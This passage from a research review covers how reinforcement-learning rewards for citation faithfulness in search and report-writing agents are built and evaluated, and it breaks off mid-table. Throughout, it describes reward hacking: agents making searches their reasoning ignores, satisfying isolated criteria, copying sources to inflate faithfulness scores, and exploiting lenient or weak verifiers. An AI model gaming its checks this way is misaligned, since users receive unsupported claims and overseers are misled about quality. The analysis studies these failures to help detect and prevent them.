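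VERITAS also scores reasoning steps rather than a finished text. Its final answers are a few words long and have no citations, so the results don't show whether the same training would make a report more faithful.

### Altering the evidence during training

In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) rewarded an agent for responding to changes in its evidence. They wanted to prevent what they call tool-call hacking, in which an agent makes correctly formatted search calls but its reasoning doesn't depend on the results.

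Their citation protocol gives every retrieved item an identifier. After each search, the agent must first state whether the results were helpful and, if so, cite the identifiers of the items it will use. A step earns 1 if the format is correct, the identifiers exist, and the citations are consistent with the agent's statement about whether the results helped. Otherwise it loses 1. This part of the reward does not check whether the cited text supports anything.

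The second part tests one randomly chosen step per attempt. If the agent called the results helpful, the training program replaces the cited text with text on an unrelated topic. If the agent called them unhelpful, the program replaces one result with an invented passage that seems relevant to the query. Let q be the probability that the model calls the original results helpful, and q′ the probability after the change. The reward is

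$$R_{\text{change}} = \begin{cases} q-q' & \text{if the agent called the results helpful,}\\ q'-q & \text{if it called them unhelpful.}\end{cases}$$

If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.2 when the useful text disappears, the reward is 0.7. The test covers only the agent's verdict on the results, so an agent could score well by recognizing whether a passage is on topic, even if its final answer came from memory. The second case also rewards the agent for trusting a relevant passage that may be false.

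The third part scores the final answer. Early in training, this score depends mostly on whether GPT-4o-mini judges that the cited evidence supports the answer, and later mostly on whether the answer is correct. The total reward is the average of the three parts.

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, first on examples written by GPT-5 and then with this reward. On average across seven question sets, a judge model marked 67.4% of the final agent's answers correct, compared with 41.9% after training on the examples alone. DeepResearcher+, an agent with the same tools and a reward for format and correctness, averaged 60.2%. It apparently wasn't trained on GPT-5's examples, so the evidence rewards may not account for the whole 7.2-point difference. Without the reward for supported answers, training became unstable and often collapsed.

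These results concern accuracy. To test the use of evidence, Ma and colleagues replaced the search results with the single word "content". DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information, while their agent called the results unhelpful and tried another tool. They say the contrast was consistent across questions, but they show only one example and give no counts. The test also resembles the changes their agent saw in training. They did not measure how often the agent's citations supported its claims.

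Cheng and colleagues had people check the answers of an agent trained with Search-G1. This method gives a correct answer after a search a higher reward if the answer depends on the retrieved text and the model could not have answered from memory. Small classifiers estimate both from the model's internal activity. In the replacement test on NQ, the 3-billion-parameter agent kept its original answer 3.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for Search-R1. Human raters found that the evidence supported 84.2% of the correct answers the Search-G1 agent gave after searching. On 600 shared questions, 36.0% of its answers were both correct and supported, compared with 35.5% for an agent rewarded by a GPT-5 judge of evidence. The human check therefore showed no clear advantage over this more conventional reward.

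### CaRR and a checklist for each question

The shortcut in the Kingston example is possible because the reward covers only the last link of a long chain. Zhang and colleagues created Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR) to cover the other links too. Before training, a language model splits each question into single-hop criteria, each stating one relationship, with placeholders for the names the agent must find. For the Kingston question, one criterion might be that hospital E1 moved into a former religious college in city E2.

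A judge model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and a simple program then apply three checks to the agent's final response:

1. The response must name every entity in the criterion. The judge doesn't compare these names with a reference list.
2. The web pages cited in the response must fully support the criterion with those names filled in. If the agent had named Ottawa, this check should have failed.
3. The criterion must connect to the final answer through other supported criteria that share entities with it. Otherwise an agent could earn credit by finding any hospital and city that fit, even if they had nothing to do with its answer.

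The second check pools the text of up to 20 cited pages, so it tests whether the agent's sources support a statement. Unlike ALCE's measures, it does not test whether each citation is attached to the right sentence.

The CaRR score is the share of criteria that pass all three checks. Zhang and colleagues combined it with correctness in a version of GRPO that they call C-GRPO. If C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and S is the CaRR score divided by the highest score in the group, the reward is

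$$R = 0.7\,C + 0.3\,C\,S .$$

Suppose two attempts reach the correct answer, but the first meets eight of ten criteria and the second meets four. The first gets a reward of 1.0 and the second gets 0.85. A third attempt that meets six criteria but gives a wrong answer gets 0.

Wrong answers get no reward because, early in training, a group often has few or no correct attempts. If every attempt could earn reward for meeting the criteria, a well-cited wrong answer could score highest in its group, and GRPO would make such answers more likely.

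### Results for the 4B and 30B models

After a supervised stage, Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters on 2,234 questions. The next table shows the percentage of correct answers on four sets of difficult search questions, as judged by GPT-5, which was not used in training. In the table, GRPO means training with correctness as the only reward. During testing, the agents could use up to 128,000 tokens, twice the limit in reinforcement learning.

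| Test set | 4B, supervised | 4B, GRPO | 4B, C-GRPO | 30B, supervised | 30B, GRPO | 30B, C-GRPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BrowseComp | 14.1 | 14.7 | 17.5 | 20.5 | 18.9 | 24.8 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 16.6 | 17.5 | 24.7 | 24.7 | 26.1 | 33.3 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 44.3 | 41.3 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 52.0 | 57.7 |
| GAIA | 46.0 | 41.1 | 50.2 | 50.8 | 51.1 | 56.3 |
| Average | 30.3 | 28.7 | 36.6 | 37.6 | 37.0 | 43.0 |

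With a higher token limit than in training, C-GRPO beat GRPO by 8.0 points on average for the smaller model and 6.0 for the larger one. With the training limit of 64,000 tokens, it led by 5.1 and 2.6 points. The lead was larger at the higher limit partly because GRPO's agents gained little from the extra tokens. During training, they made fewer and fewer searches, while C-GRPO's agents eventually began to make more.

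Sijia Luo and colleagues retrained C-GRPO as a baseline for their own method, using different questions and a different judge from the original experiment. Across five test sets, C-GRPO beat GRPO by 1.3 points for a 4B model and 1.8 for a 30B model. On the newer version of xbench-DeepSearch, it was at least 2 points worse than GRPO at both sizes. The overall advantage was much smaller than in the original experiment, but they may have tuned C-GRPO less carefully because it was a baseline, as Wen Luo and colleagues may have done when they retrained factuality rewards.

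Zhang and colleagues also changed parts of the reward for the 4B model. The results are averages over the same four test sets as in their main experiment.

| Version of C-GRPO, 4B | Average accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Full method | 36.6 |
| Without entity identification | 34.3 |
| Without the connection check | 31.9 |
| Criteria rewarded for wrong answers too | 27.1 |
| Weight of criteria lowered from 0.3 to 0.1 | 30.8 |
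| Weight of criteria raised from 0.3 to 0.5 | 32.4 |

Rewarding wrong answers for the criteria they met did the most harm, leaving the model less accurate than it was after the supervised stage. Without the connection check, the agent learned to satisfy isolated criteria with entities unrelated to its answer. None of these tests removed the citation check, so they don't show how much of the gain came from rewarding citations rather than complete solutions.

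Zhang and colleagues compared evidence use directly, on BrowseComp questions that all three versions of the 30B agent solved within 64,000 tokens. Each question had 10.1 criteria on average. After the supervised stage, the cited pages supported 6.2 of them, and 4.5 were also connected to the answer. Further training with GRPO, which rewarded only correct answers, lowered these numbers to 5.3 and 4.0. Training with C-GRPO, which also used CaRR, instead raised them to 6.6 and 5.2.

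However, this comparison uses the same three checks as the reward. People reviewed the decisions of the judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, on only ten of the 30B model's attempts, all from before reinforcement learning. They agreed with 97.7% of its entity decisions and 95.1% of its citation-support decisions. That makes it a good judge of ordinary responses, but nobody checked whether it stayed accurate on responses that training had optimized to satisfy it. According to THUDM's *Chaining the Evidence* repository (2026), the trained models are public, so other researchers could run this test.

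### From short answers to reports

Zhang and colleagues also claim that the training transfers to long reports. They tested their agents on DeepResearch Bench, a set of PhD-level tasks that require research reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the reports for comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability.

The 30B model's overall score was 37.5 after the supervised stage, 39.3 with GRPO and 42.0 with C-GRPO. The 4B model's scores were 33.8, 34.8 and 37.5. Rewarding correct answers alone, as GRPO did, raised the 30B model's score by 1.8 points, compared with 4.5 for C-GRPO. C-GRPO's advantage over GRPO was largest in insight (4.2 points) and comprehensiveness (3.7), plausibly because the agent had learned to work through every part of a question.

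These scores are good evidence that the reports improved in the judge's view, since neither the judge nor the task was used in training. But they measure report quality, and a comprehensive, readable report can still have citations that don't support its sentences. Such citations wouldn't necessarily lower any of the four scores. *DR Tulu* and *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) instead reward the citations in the reports themselves.

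## Rewarding citations in agents that write long reports, 2025–2026

A research report can contain dozens of cited statements, and there is usually no reference answer to compare it with. Zhang and colleagues trained their search agents only on short answers, but two other groups trained models directly on report writing and made citation quality part of the reward. Both groups started from Qwen3-8B, used GRPO, and report large gains in citation precision and recall. Neither tested the effect of the citation reward separately from the rest of the training.

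### DR Tulu and its evolving rubrics

In *DR Tulu*, Rulin Shao, Akari Asai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model that can search Google, open web pages and search scientific papers. Each search result is a snippet with an identifier. In its report, the model puts each claim inside a tag that names the supporting snippet, so a reader can check a short passage instead of a whole web page. On questions about scientific literature, its reports average about 1,900 tokens and 36 citations.

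The supervised stage used about 16,000 examples, most of them written by GPT-5 using similar tools. The researchers discarded short answers that didn't match the reference answer and any examples with formatting errors. They did not check whether the citations in the long reports supported the text.

Reinforcement learning then uses about 9,000 questions that call for long answers, with eight reports sampled per question. Most of the reward comes from a rubric. For most questions, a language model searches for relevant documents and writes criteria based on them. During training, GPT-4.1 reads the eight reports along with their search results and adds criteria that separate the better reports from the worse ones. Positive criteria reward useful information that some reports contain, and negative criteria penalize bad habits. For each question, the training program keeps up to five added criteria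 on which the reports' scores vary most.

GPT-4.1-mini scores each criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1. If criterion k has weight wₖ and score sₖ, the rubric reward is

$$R_{\text{rubric}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}.$$

Suppose a question has three positive criteria with weight 1 and one negative criterion with weight −1. A report that scores 1, 1 and 0.5 on the positive criteria earns 0.83 if it avoids the habit that the negative criterion penalizes, and 0.5 if it fully shows that habit.

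Searching makes the criteria more specific. Of the criteria based on search results, 56% specified what the report should state about a topic, compared with 22% of those a model wrote from memory. But the rubric judge receives only the question, the final report and one criterion, so it can detect that a report has citations but can't compare them with the snippets they refer to.

### How the citation reward works

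Three smaller rewards cover formatting, the number of searches and citations. For the citation reward, a program splits the report into claims, and GPT-4.1-mini compares each claim c with all the snippets it cites, joined together. It gives two scores:

- Recall, r(c), is 1 if the snippets fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partially support it and 0 if they don't. A claim without a citation scores 1 if it needs none and 0 if it needs one.
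- Precision, p(c), is 1 if the snippets are relevant to the claim and 0 if they aren't. A claim without a citation scores 1.

The reward combines them as

$$f(c)=\frac{2\,r(c)\,p(c)}{r(c)+p(c)}, \qquad R_{\text{cite}} = 0.6\,\bar f + 0.4\,v,$$

where f(c) is 0 if both scores are 0, f̄ is its average over all claims, and v is the share of cited identifiers that belong to real snippets.

The precision score has little effect. A snippet that supports a claim even partially is also relevant to it, so p should be 1 whenever r is above 0. So in practice f is 1 for full support, 0.67 for partial support and 0 for none. ALCE's precision measure penalizes a useless citation placed beside a good one, but this reward usually won't, because the judge receives the snippets together.

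A report might contain four claims: one that its snippets fully support, one that they partially support, one that they don't support, and a transition that needs no citation. The average of f is 0.67, and if all the identifiers are real, the reward is 0.80. Deleting the unsupported claim raises the reward to 0.93. Keeping that claim and adding four more transitions instead raises the reward from 0.80 to 0.90. A report whose citations are all real but support nothing can still earn 0.4.

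Shao and colleagues note that a model could exploit this reward by copying search results verbatim to maximize citation precision, or by adding many irrelevant but well-cited statements after an overly long paragraph written to satisfy the rubric. They expected the negative criteria to suppress such behaviour, but they don't report how common copying was before or after training. They demonstrated the negative criteria on a different fault. When they trained a model repeatedly on one request for a survey paper, some of its answers contained Python code, and the evolving rubrics made such answers less common.

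### Citation scores at each stage

The main citation test is SQAv2, a set of 100 questions about scientific literature. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores the answers. Citation recall counts only the statements that need a citation. SQAv2 also measures how well the report covers a rubric and how much of the report is relevant (answer precision). The table shows DR Tulu's scores during training. The scores after 1,000 steps come from *DEEPRUBRIC*.

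| Stage | Citation precision | Citation recall | Rubric coverage | Answer precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B with search | 53.7 | 40.3 | 42.8 | 92.1 |
| After the supervised stage | 65.3 | 51.6 | 81.4 | 91.0 |
| 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning | 90.6 | 76.1 | 84.8 | 95.4 |
| 1,900 steps | 88.6 | 73.7 | 89.6 | 95.4 |
| 4,000 steps | 90.5 | 71.6 | 92.4 | 98.8 |

The supervised stage raised citation precision by 11.6 points and recall by 11.3. The first 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning added 25.3 points of precision and 24.5 of recall, more than twice as much. In the earlier experiments on supplied passages, imitation usually produced most of the improvement.

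Citation quality stopped improving after that. Between steps 1,000 and 4,000, rubric coverage rose by 7.6 points while citation recall fell by 4.5, so the model was supporting a smaller share of the statements that needed a citation.

### What caused the rise

Shao and colleagues used the citation reward for the first 650 steps and again near the end of training. They turned it off in between because it had stopped improving and was slowing training. Each step produced 256 reports, so checking every claim took thousands of calls to the judge.

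The researchers continued training from step 650 to step 1,300 twice, once with the citation reward and once without it, to see whether the reward still mattered. The average score over four benchmarks was 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without it, and on SQAv2 the scores were 86.4 and 86.7. Differences this small could be noise, since search results vary. When the researchers repeated the same Google searches a short time apart, on average only 7.7 of the top ten results were the same.

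Shao and colleagues conclude that the rubrics, not the citation reward, produced most of the improvement. This is reasonable for overall report quality after step 650, but the comparison provides much less evidence about citations, because both runs had already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps. They also report only overall benchmark scores for this comparison, without separate figures for citation precision and recall.

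The overall SQAv2 score is the average of the four measures in the table, so it can rise while citation scores fall. In the main run, citation precision fell by 2.0 points and recall by 2.4 between steps 1,000 and 1,900, when the citation reward was off. Rubric coverage rose by 4.8, so the overall score went up by 0.1.

At step 3,350, the researchers turned the citation reward back on "due to citation performance dropping" and kept it on until training ended at step 4,000. This suggests that the reward does help maintain citation quality, and that the 650-step comparison was too short to show it. The evidence is weak, though, because there was no parallel run in which the reward stayed off.

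The citation reward probably contributed much of the early gain, since it is the only part of the training that directly checks whether snippets support the claims that cite them. The rubrics probably can't explain the gain by themselves, because their judge never compares a citation with its snippet. They could have helped indirectly, for example by leading the model to search better and rely less on memory. Confirming the citation reward's contribution would require a training run that omits it from the first step, with citation precision and recall reported separately.

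Shao and colleagues also tried using citation quality as a filter. They sampled reports from the supervised model, kept those that scored above 0.6 on both rubric coverage and citation precision, and added them to the supervised training data. The resulting model was slightly better at first, but after reinforcement learning it scored lower on SQAv2 and the medical benchmark HealthBench than the model trained without the extra data.

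### DeepRubric

Zhu, Wei and colleagues built the training questions for *DEEPRUBRIC* in the opposite order, starting with the evidence. A language model takes a broad topic, divides it into narrower questions and retrieves documents for each, producing a tree with about 55 nodes. It then uses the tree to write a research question and an average of seven criteria for judging the answer. About 58% of the criteria are factual, and each of these comes with supporting documents. GPT-5.1 checked the results and revised 91.5% of them, leaving 9,064 questions with rubrics.

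The supervised stage used only 200 examples written by GPT-5.1. Reinforcement learning then ran for 140 steps and took about 750 GPU-hours, compared with 9,700 for the first 1,900 steps of DR Tulu. Part of the saving came from searching stored copies of Wikipedia and scientific papers instead of the live web. The reward is

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{rubric}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{cite}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{search}}.$$

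For factual criteria, the judge receives the supporting documents from the tree, so the rubric reward checks some of the report's facts against evidence. The report may not cite those documents, however. Only the citation reward compares claims with the sources the report cites for them.

The citation reward is adapted from DR Tulu's, and the average claim score again makes up 60% of it. The rest depends mainly on whether the identifiers are real and the cited text is long enough to be meaningful, with smaller bonuses for spreading citations through the report and using at least six different snippets. Since the citation reward has a weight of 0.2, judgments about whether snippets support claims account for at most 0.12 of the total reward.

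These judgments are also lenient. The precision prompt counts a snippet as relevant if "some key points of the statement are supported by or extracted from the snippet." The recall prompt gives full marks if the snippet supports most of the statement, and half marks if it supports more than half and a small part is missing or contradicted.

Suppose a report states that a trial enrolled 400 patients at 12 hospitals, ended in 2019 and found that a treatment reduced deaths by 30%. If the snippet matches except that the reduction is 3%, the judge could still call the statement partially supported, and it would earn 0.67 despite misreporting the main result. The recall prompt also describes fully supported statements as almost identical to parts of the snippet, which favours copying.

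The table gives the citation scores for DeepRubric-8B on SQAv2. The first row is the same untrained model as in the DR Tulu table.

| Stage | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B with search | 53.7 | 40.3 |
| After the supervised stage | 83.9 | 61.4 |
| 75 steps of reinforcement learning | 89.3 | 72.1 |
| 140 steps | 91.5 | 72.2 |

Reinforcement learning added 7.6 points of precision and 10.8 of recall. The supervised stage accounted for about four-fifths of the total gain in precision and two-thirds of the gain in recall. Its 200 examples produced much better citation scores than DR Tulu's 16,000, although the two models finished at similar levels. Some of DR Tulu's large gain from reinforcement learning may therefore have made up for weak citation training in its supervised stage. The two projects also used different prompts and teacher models, so it isn't possible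 to tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

Zhu and colleagues did not train a version without the citation reward. In their ablations, they kept that reward the same and changed only how the rubrics were written. After 75 steps, the model trained with rubrics from evidence trees scored 85.1 overall on SQAv2, compared with 80.6 for a model whose rubrics came from searching for each finished question.

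### Can the rubrics detect false statements?

Zhu and colleagues also tested the rubrics directly. They took 750 reports written by DeepRubric-8B and made a second version of each, changing three to five facts, such as names and dates, to plausible but false ones. A judge scored both versions with the same rubric. Counting ties as half, the original scored higher 93.9% of the time with rubrics from evidence trees and 86.8% of the time with search-based rubrics.

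A reward based on evidence trees is therefore better at distinguishing true reports from false ones. But the test evaluated only the rubrics, so it doesn't show that the trained model makes fewer false statements. The test is also easier than the judge's task in training. The reports in each pair were identical except for several errors, whereas the reports GRPO compares can differ in content, length and organization, any of which may affect the scores more than a single wrong date. None of the errors were in the citations, so the test also doesn't show whether the rubrics detect bad ones.

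Zhu and colleagues also asked three evaluators with research experience to compare reports by DeepRubric-8B and DR Tulu. The evaluators read 30 pairs without knowing which model had written which report. By majority vote, DeepRubric-8B's citations were better in 11 pairs, worse in 7 and tied in 12. Its factual accuracy and evidence were better in 15 pairs, worse in 7 and tied in 8. These margins are small enough to be chance. Both models had also trained with a citation reward, so the comparison can't measure the reward's effect.

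Human judgments of such reports are also less reliable than they might seem. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), specialists with PhD-level knowledge judged claims whose correct labels were already known. Without help, they got only 60.8% right. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after three further rounds in which they reviewed evidence from an automatic checker that disagreed with the existing labels. They were judging whether claims were true, which is harder than comparing a sentence with its cited passage, but the evaluators of DeepRubric-8B had to consider both.

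### How independent the tests were

Each group trained with one judge and tested with another. GPT-4.1-mini scored DR Tulu's citations during training, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored DeepRubric-8B's. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored both models on SQAv2, so the gains can't come from the kind of direct leak that Aly and colleagues found when the same checker was used for training and testing.

The training and test judges still used the same method, comparing each claim with the text attached to its citation. For DR Tulu, that text is usually a snippet. OpenAI's Deep Research and some other commercial systems cite only web addresses, so Shao and colleagues downloaded the whole page for the judge to read. OpenAI's system scored 77.4 for citation precision and 43.1 for recall, well below DR Tulu, but the two systems were judged against different kinds of evidence.

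Checking a claim against a snippet can be stricter than checking it against the whole page, because the supporting text has to be in the excerpt. But a snippet can also mislead if the surrounding text changes its meaning. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, looked for such problems in open multi-agent research systems. Snippets lacked necessary context 3.8% of the time in Nvidia's AI-Q and 6.4% in MS-Agent. A reward that compares claims only with snippets would miss these errors.

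How a system handles citations also greatly affects its score. GPT-5 scored 67.8 for precision and 45.6 for recall with its own search, but 42.5 and 33.7 with DR Tulu's search tools. Ai2 ScholarQA, a fixed procedure that uses Claude Sonnet to write literature reviews, scored 92.4 and 81.2, better than either trained model.

Shao and colleagues found another sign that the reward and the tests measure different things. A model that skipped the supervised stage earned more reward during training than one that completed it, but did much worse on the benchmarks. They suggest it may have learned to satisfy preferences of GPT-4.1-mini that the test judges don't share. Another possible cause is that the judge chooses between reports on superficial features when all the reports in a group are poor. Among runs from the same starting model, however, those with higher reward usually had better test scores.

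### A test based on experts' assessments

Shao and colleagues also built GeneticDiseasesQA, a set of 47 questions about 24 disease-causing gene variants. The answers come from assessments that medical and genetics experts published to help decide which variants are suitable for a type of gene therapy. The researchers blocked the original publication from their search tools and did no training for this task.

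One of the test's four scores is the share of cited statements that agree with the source text the system retrieved. The others cover whether the report contains the experts' answer, whether it cites the requested type of evidence, and whether it relates several sources to each other. Shao and colleagues report that DR Tulu matched or exceeded commercial research systems on the test.

GPT-4.1 checked the model's citations, while the experts only supplied the answers. GPT-4.1 belongs to the same model family as the training judge, and its instructions were also lenient. When only a source's title was available, it had to count the source as supporting a claim if the title suggested that the paper was likely relevant. The test is good evidence that DR Tulu can work in an unfamiliar specialist field, but weaker evidence that its citations are accurate.

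### Outside audits

Unsupported citations are common in commercial research systems too. In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues audited several of these systems and found citation accuracy between 40% and 80%.

An outside group has also audited DR Tulu. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used a modified version of VeriScore to extract claims from reports and compare them with the full text of the cited pages. They tested four systems that provide citations on three sets of research questions written by experts. The table shows the claims that the cited pages supported, first as a percentage of cited claims and then as a percentage of all claims, including those without citations.

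| System | Cited claims: ResearchRubrics | Cited claims: Dr. Bench | Cited claims: ResearcherBench | All claims: ResearchRubrics | All claims: Dr. Bench | All claims: ResearcherBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DR Tulu | 64.7 | 63.4 | 79.0 | 46.3 | 49.2 | 62.1 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 63.6 | 63.5 | 80.3 | 28.8 | 33.5 | 41.4 |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 72.5 | 74.2 | 82.6 | 39.7 | 46.1 | 51.8 |
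| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 71.7 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 56.4 | 64.1 | 64.8 |

The pages DR Tulu cited supported its claims about as often as those cited by OpenAI's system, whereas on SQAv2 DR Tulu's citation precision had been more than 11 points higher. LangChain's system was more accurate than DR Tulu on all three sets, although it only prompts general-purpose GPT-4.1 models and has no citation training of its own.

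DR Tulu did better than OpenAI's system on the second measure in this audit because it cited sources for more of its claims, not because its citations were more accurate. Dividing one measure by the other suggests that it cited sources for 72% to 79% of its claims, compared with 45% to 53% for OpenAI's system. This is consistent with a reward that penalizes missing citations.

The share of supported citations was also much lower than on SQAv2, where DR Tulu's precision was around 90%. The high precision on SQAv2 did not carry over to full-page checks on other questions. But the gap doesn't measure how much the training inflated the SQAv2 score, because the audit also used a different way of splitting reports into claims, a different judge and possibly a different version of the model. The audit has no scores for the supervised model either, so it can't show how much reinforcement learning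 improved the citations.

Bingsen Chen and colleagues then asked each system to revise its report. After a request to add or correct one piece of content, the share of citations that the cited pages supported fell by 4 to 6 points for DR Tulu and by 10 to 17 points for OpenAI's system. DR Tulu's revisions also damaged 23.5% of the required content that its first draft had covered. Its training had rewarded only single reports, so it had not been directly rewarded for preserving good material during a revision.

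Some citation errors can be fixed without training. In AI-Q, Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7% of the errors in final reports to the agent that assembles the report. About 31% of that agent's errors were statements its inputs did not support, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as using uncited notes or leaving out a source. They told the agent to avoid uncited information and gave it the original snippets in place of other agents' notes. Together, these changes raised citation recall by 5% and citation precision by 3 to 7 percentage points without making the reports worse.

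## Checking the gains with verifiers kept out of training, 2026

Unlike the outside audit of DR Tulu, several 2026 studies compared models before and after training, using verifiers that had no part in the reward. Some also scored intermediate checkpoints to see when the training verifier's score stopped reflecting real improvement.

### How a weak verifier's errors grow

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared rubric scores from the verifier used in training with scores from judges kept out of it. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own list of criteria, such as naming at least three symptoms. In each subject, GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward for one run and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B for another. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then judged the same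 answers by the same criteria, so any gap between the panel's scores and the training verifier's came from the difference in verifiers.

The researchers first measured how often each verifier agreed with the panel on the untrained model's answers. Then, every 25 steps during training, they took the criteria that the training verifier had just started to credit and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected, weighting the criteria by importance.

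| Training verifier | Agreement before training, medical / science | Wrongly granted new credit, medical | Wrongly granted new credit, science |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% / 75.8% | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% / 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In the medical run, the weak verifier disagreed with the panel on about a sixth of the criteria at the start of training. By the end, about two-thirds of the new credit it granted was wrong. A verifier's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy late in training, and CaRR's judge was tested only on ordinary answers.

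Training with the weak verifier still helped at first. On HealthBench, which has its own rubrics written by physicians, the medical model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 in the first 200 steps, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong verifier, the score reached 0.316. Stopping the weak run early would have preserved its best result, but the weak verifier's own score kept rising, so anyone watching only that score would have had no reason to stop.

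Mahmoud and colleagues sorted by cause more than 53,000 criteria that a verifier had wrongly marked as met. In 36% of cases the answer met only part of the criterion, and in 35% the verifier counted something the answer had not stated. In the other 29%, the answer only contained a related idea or matched the topic. Citation verifiers can make similar mistakes, such as passing a source that supports half a sentence or merely covers the same subject.

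Even with a better verifier, the gains in the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B depended on how the answers were judged. A panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it did not. The panel's average rating for completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63 out of 7, while factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and answers had nearly tripled in length. When judging without the rubric, the panel had instructions to mark down long lists that contained errors, which may have widened the gap.

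The rubrics covered medicine and science, and no verifier compared a claim with a cited source, so the percentages don't apply to citation rewards. Each setting had only one training run. The panel is a better reference for the weak verifier than for the strong one. On a separate set of answers, the panel's members scored 79 to 81 out of 100 for agreement with human experts, while the strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80 and the weak one, GPT-4o-mini, scored 75 to 76.

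### Cheap verifiers and lenient ones

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial rubrics with up to 12 different verifiers. Three frontier models then scored the results. Models trained with the open model Gemma 4 26B as verifier came within one point of the best result on average, although Gemma cost about 99% less to run than the three judges. Models trained with an even cheaper verifier came within three points.

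Verifiers that agreed more closely with the frontier judges did not always train better models. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with them more than Grok 4.20 did, but Qwen3-8B scored 0.37 on HealthBench after training with GPT-OSS-20B and 0.46 after training with Grok. Very weak verifiers could still do harm, and one left the smallest model well below its starting score. Plesner and colleagues picked out Gemma after seeing the training results, so their study doesn't offer a tested way to choose a verifier in advance.

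Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, asked the same question about citations. They wrote a long report, altered many of its claims or sources, and had eight models judge 624 citations. In one example, the report called a Taylor series a finite sum and cited a calculus textbook, which is relevant but doesn't support the claim because it defines the series as an infinite sum. A person reviewed the correct label for every citation.

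The judges' F1 scores for deciding whether the source supported the claim ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and the differences were within the margin of error. But judges with similar F1 scores differed considerably in how lenient they were. If 20 of 100 citations are good, a judge that accepts 15 good and 5 bad ones has an F1 of 0.75, and so does a judge that accepts 18 good and 10 bad. The second judge accepts twice as many bad citations, and training with it would reward them. Leung and colleagues trained no model, so they didn't measure how much this matters in practice.

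### Why copying raises a faithfulness score

All these problems start with a verifier's mistakes or a rubric's omissions. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found a problem that can arise even when the verifier judges every sentence correctly. They studied answers written from supplied passages, where the reward was the share of sentences that were supported. The training verifier was Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a small model built to check statements against documents.

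Their prompt asked for answers in the model's own words. They counted a sentence as copied if at least half its words were in strings of five or more words that matched the passages word for word. They counted all other sentences as self-written.

Take an answer with n sentences, of which n_c are copied and n_a are self-written. Let s_c be the share of copied sentences that the verifier accepts, and s_a the share of self-written ones. The number of supported sentences is then n_c s_c + n_a s_a. With ρ = n_c/n as the share of copied sentences, dividing by n gives

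$$R = \rho\,s_c + (1-\rho)\,s_a = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a).$$

If the verifier accepts copied sentences more often than self-written ones, the reward rises with ρ even when s_a stays the same.

Before training, Qwen3.5-9B's answers to ASQA questions had support for 95.8% of copied sentences and 84.7% of self-written ones. At those rates, an answer with two copied sentences out of ten has an expected reward of

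$$0.847 + 0.2 \times 0.111 = 0.869.$$

With eight copied sentences the reward is 0.936. The model has become no better at writing supported sentences of its own.

Self-written sentences were unsupported more often than copied ones in all four models that Pham and colleagues tested, on each of four question sets. The gap was largest on ELI5, where 23.9% of Qwen3.5-9B's self-written sentences were unsupported, compared with 3.0% of its copied ones. In RAGTruth, a collection of answers written by various models, human annotators marked errors in 12.2% of self-written sentences and 1.9% of copied ones.

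Copying makes an answer more faithful, and a more accurate verifier would still favour it. Whether copying counts as reward hacking depends on what users want from the system. It is fine if they want quotations. But if they want an explanation that combines several passages, a higher score from copying doesn't mean the system has become better at writing one.

### What Qwen3.5-9B learned from the reward

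Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on questions from ASQA and RAGTruth. They first ran GRPO with the faithfulness reward alone, then tried two common safeguards. One run added a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model drifts from its original behaviour. Another used both the KL penalty and a copy penalty, which lowers the reward in proportion to the share of copied words. The copy penalty was set so that copying a sentence should earn no more than writing a new one. They also trained the model with DPO, using answers ranked by the same reward.

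The table shows the results on ASQA. Empty sentences are supported self-written sentences that the verifier would accept given only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Exact match is ALCE's correctness score for ASQA.

| Training of Qwen3.5-9B | Reward | Words copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
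| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
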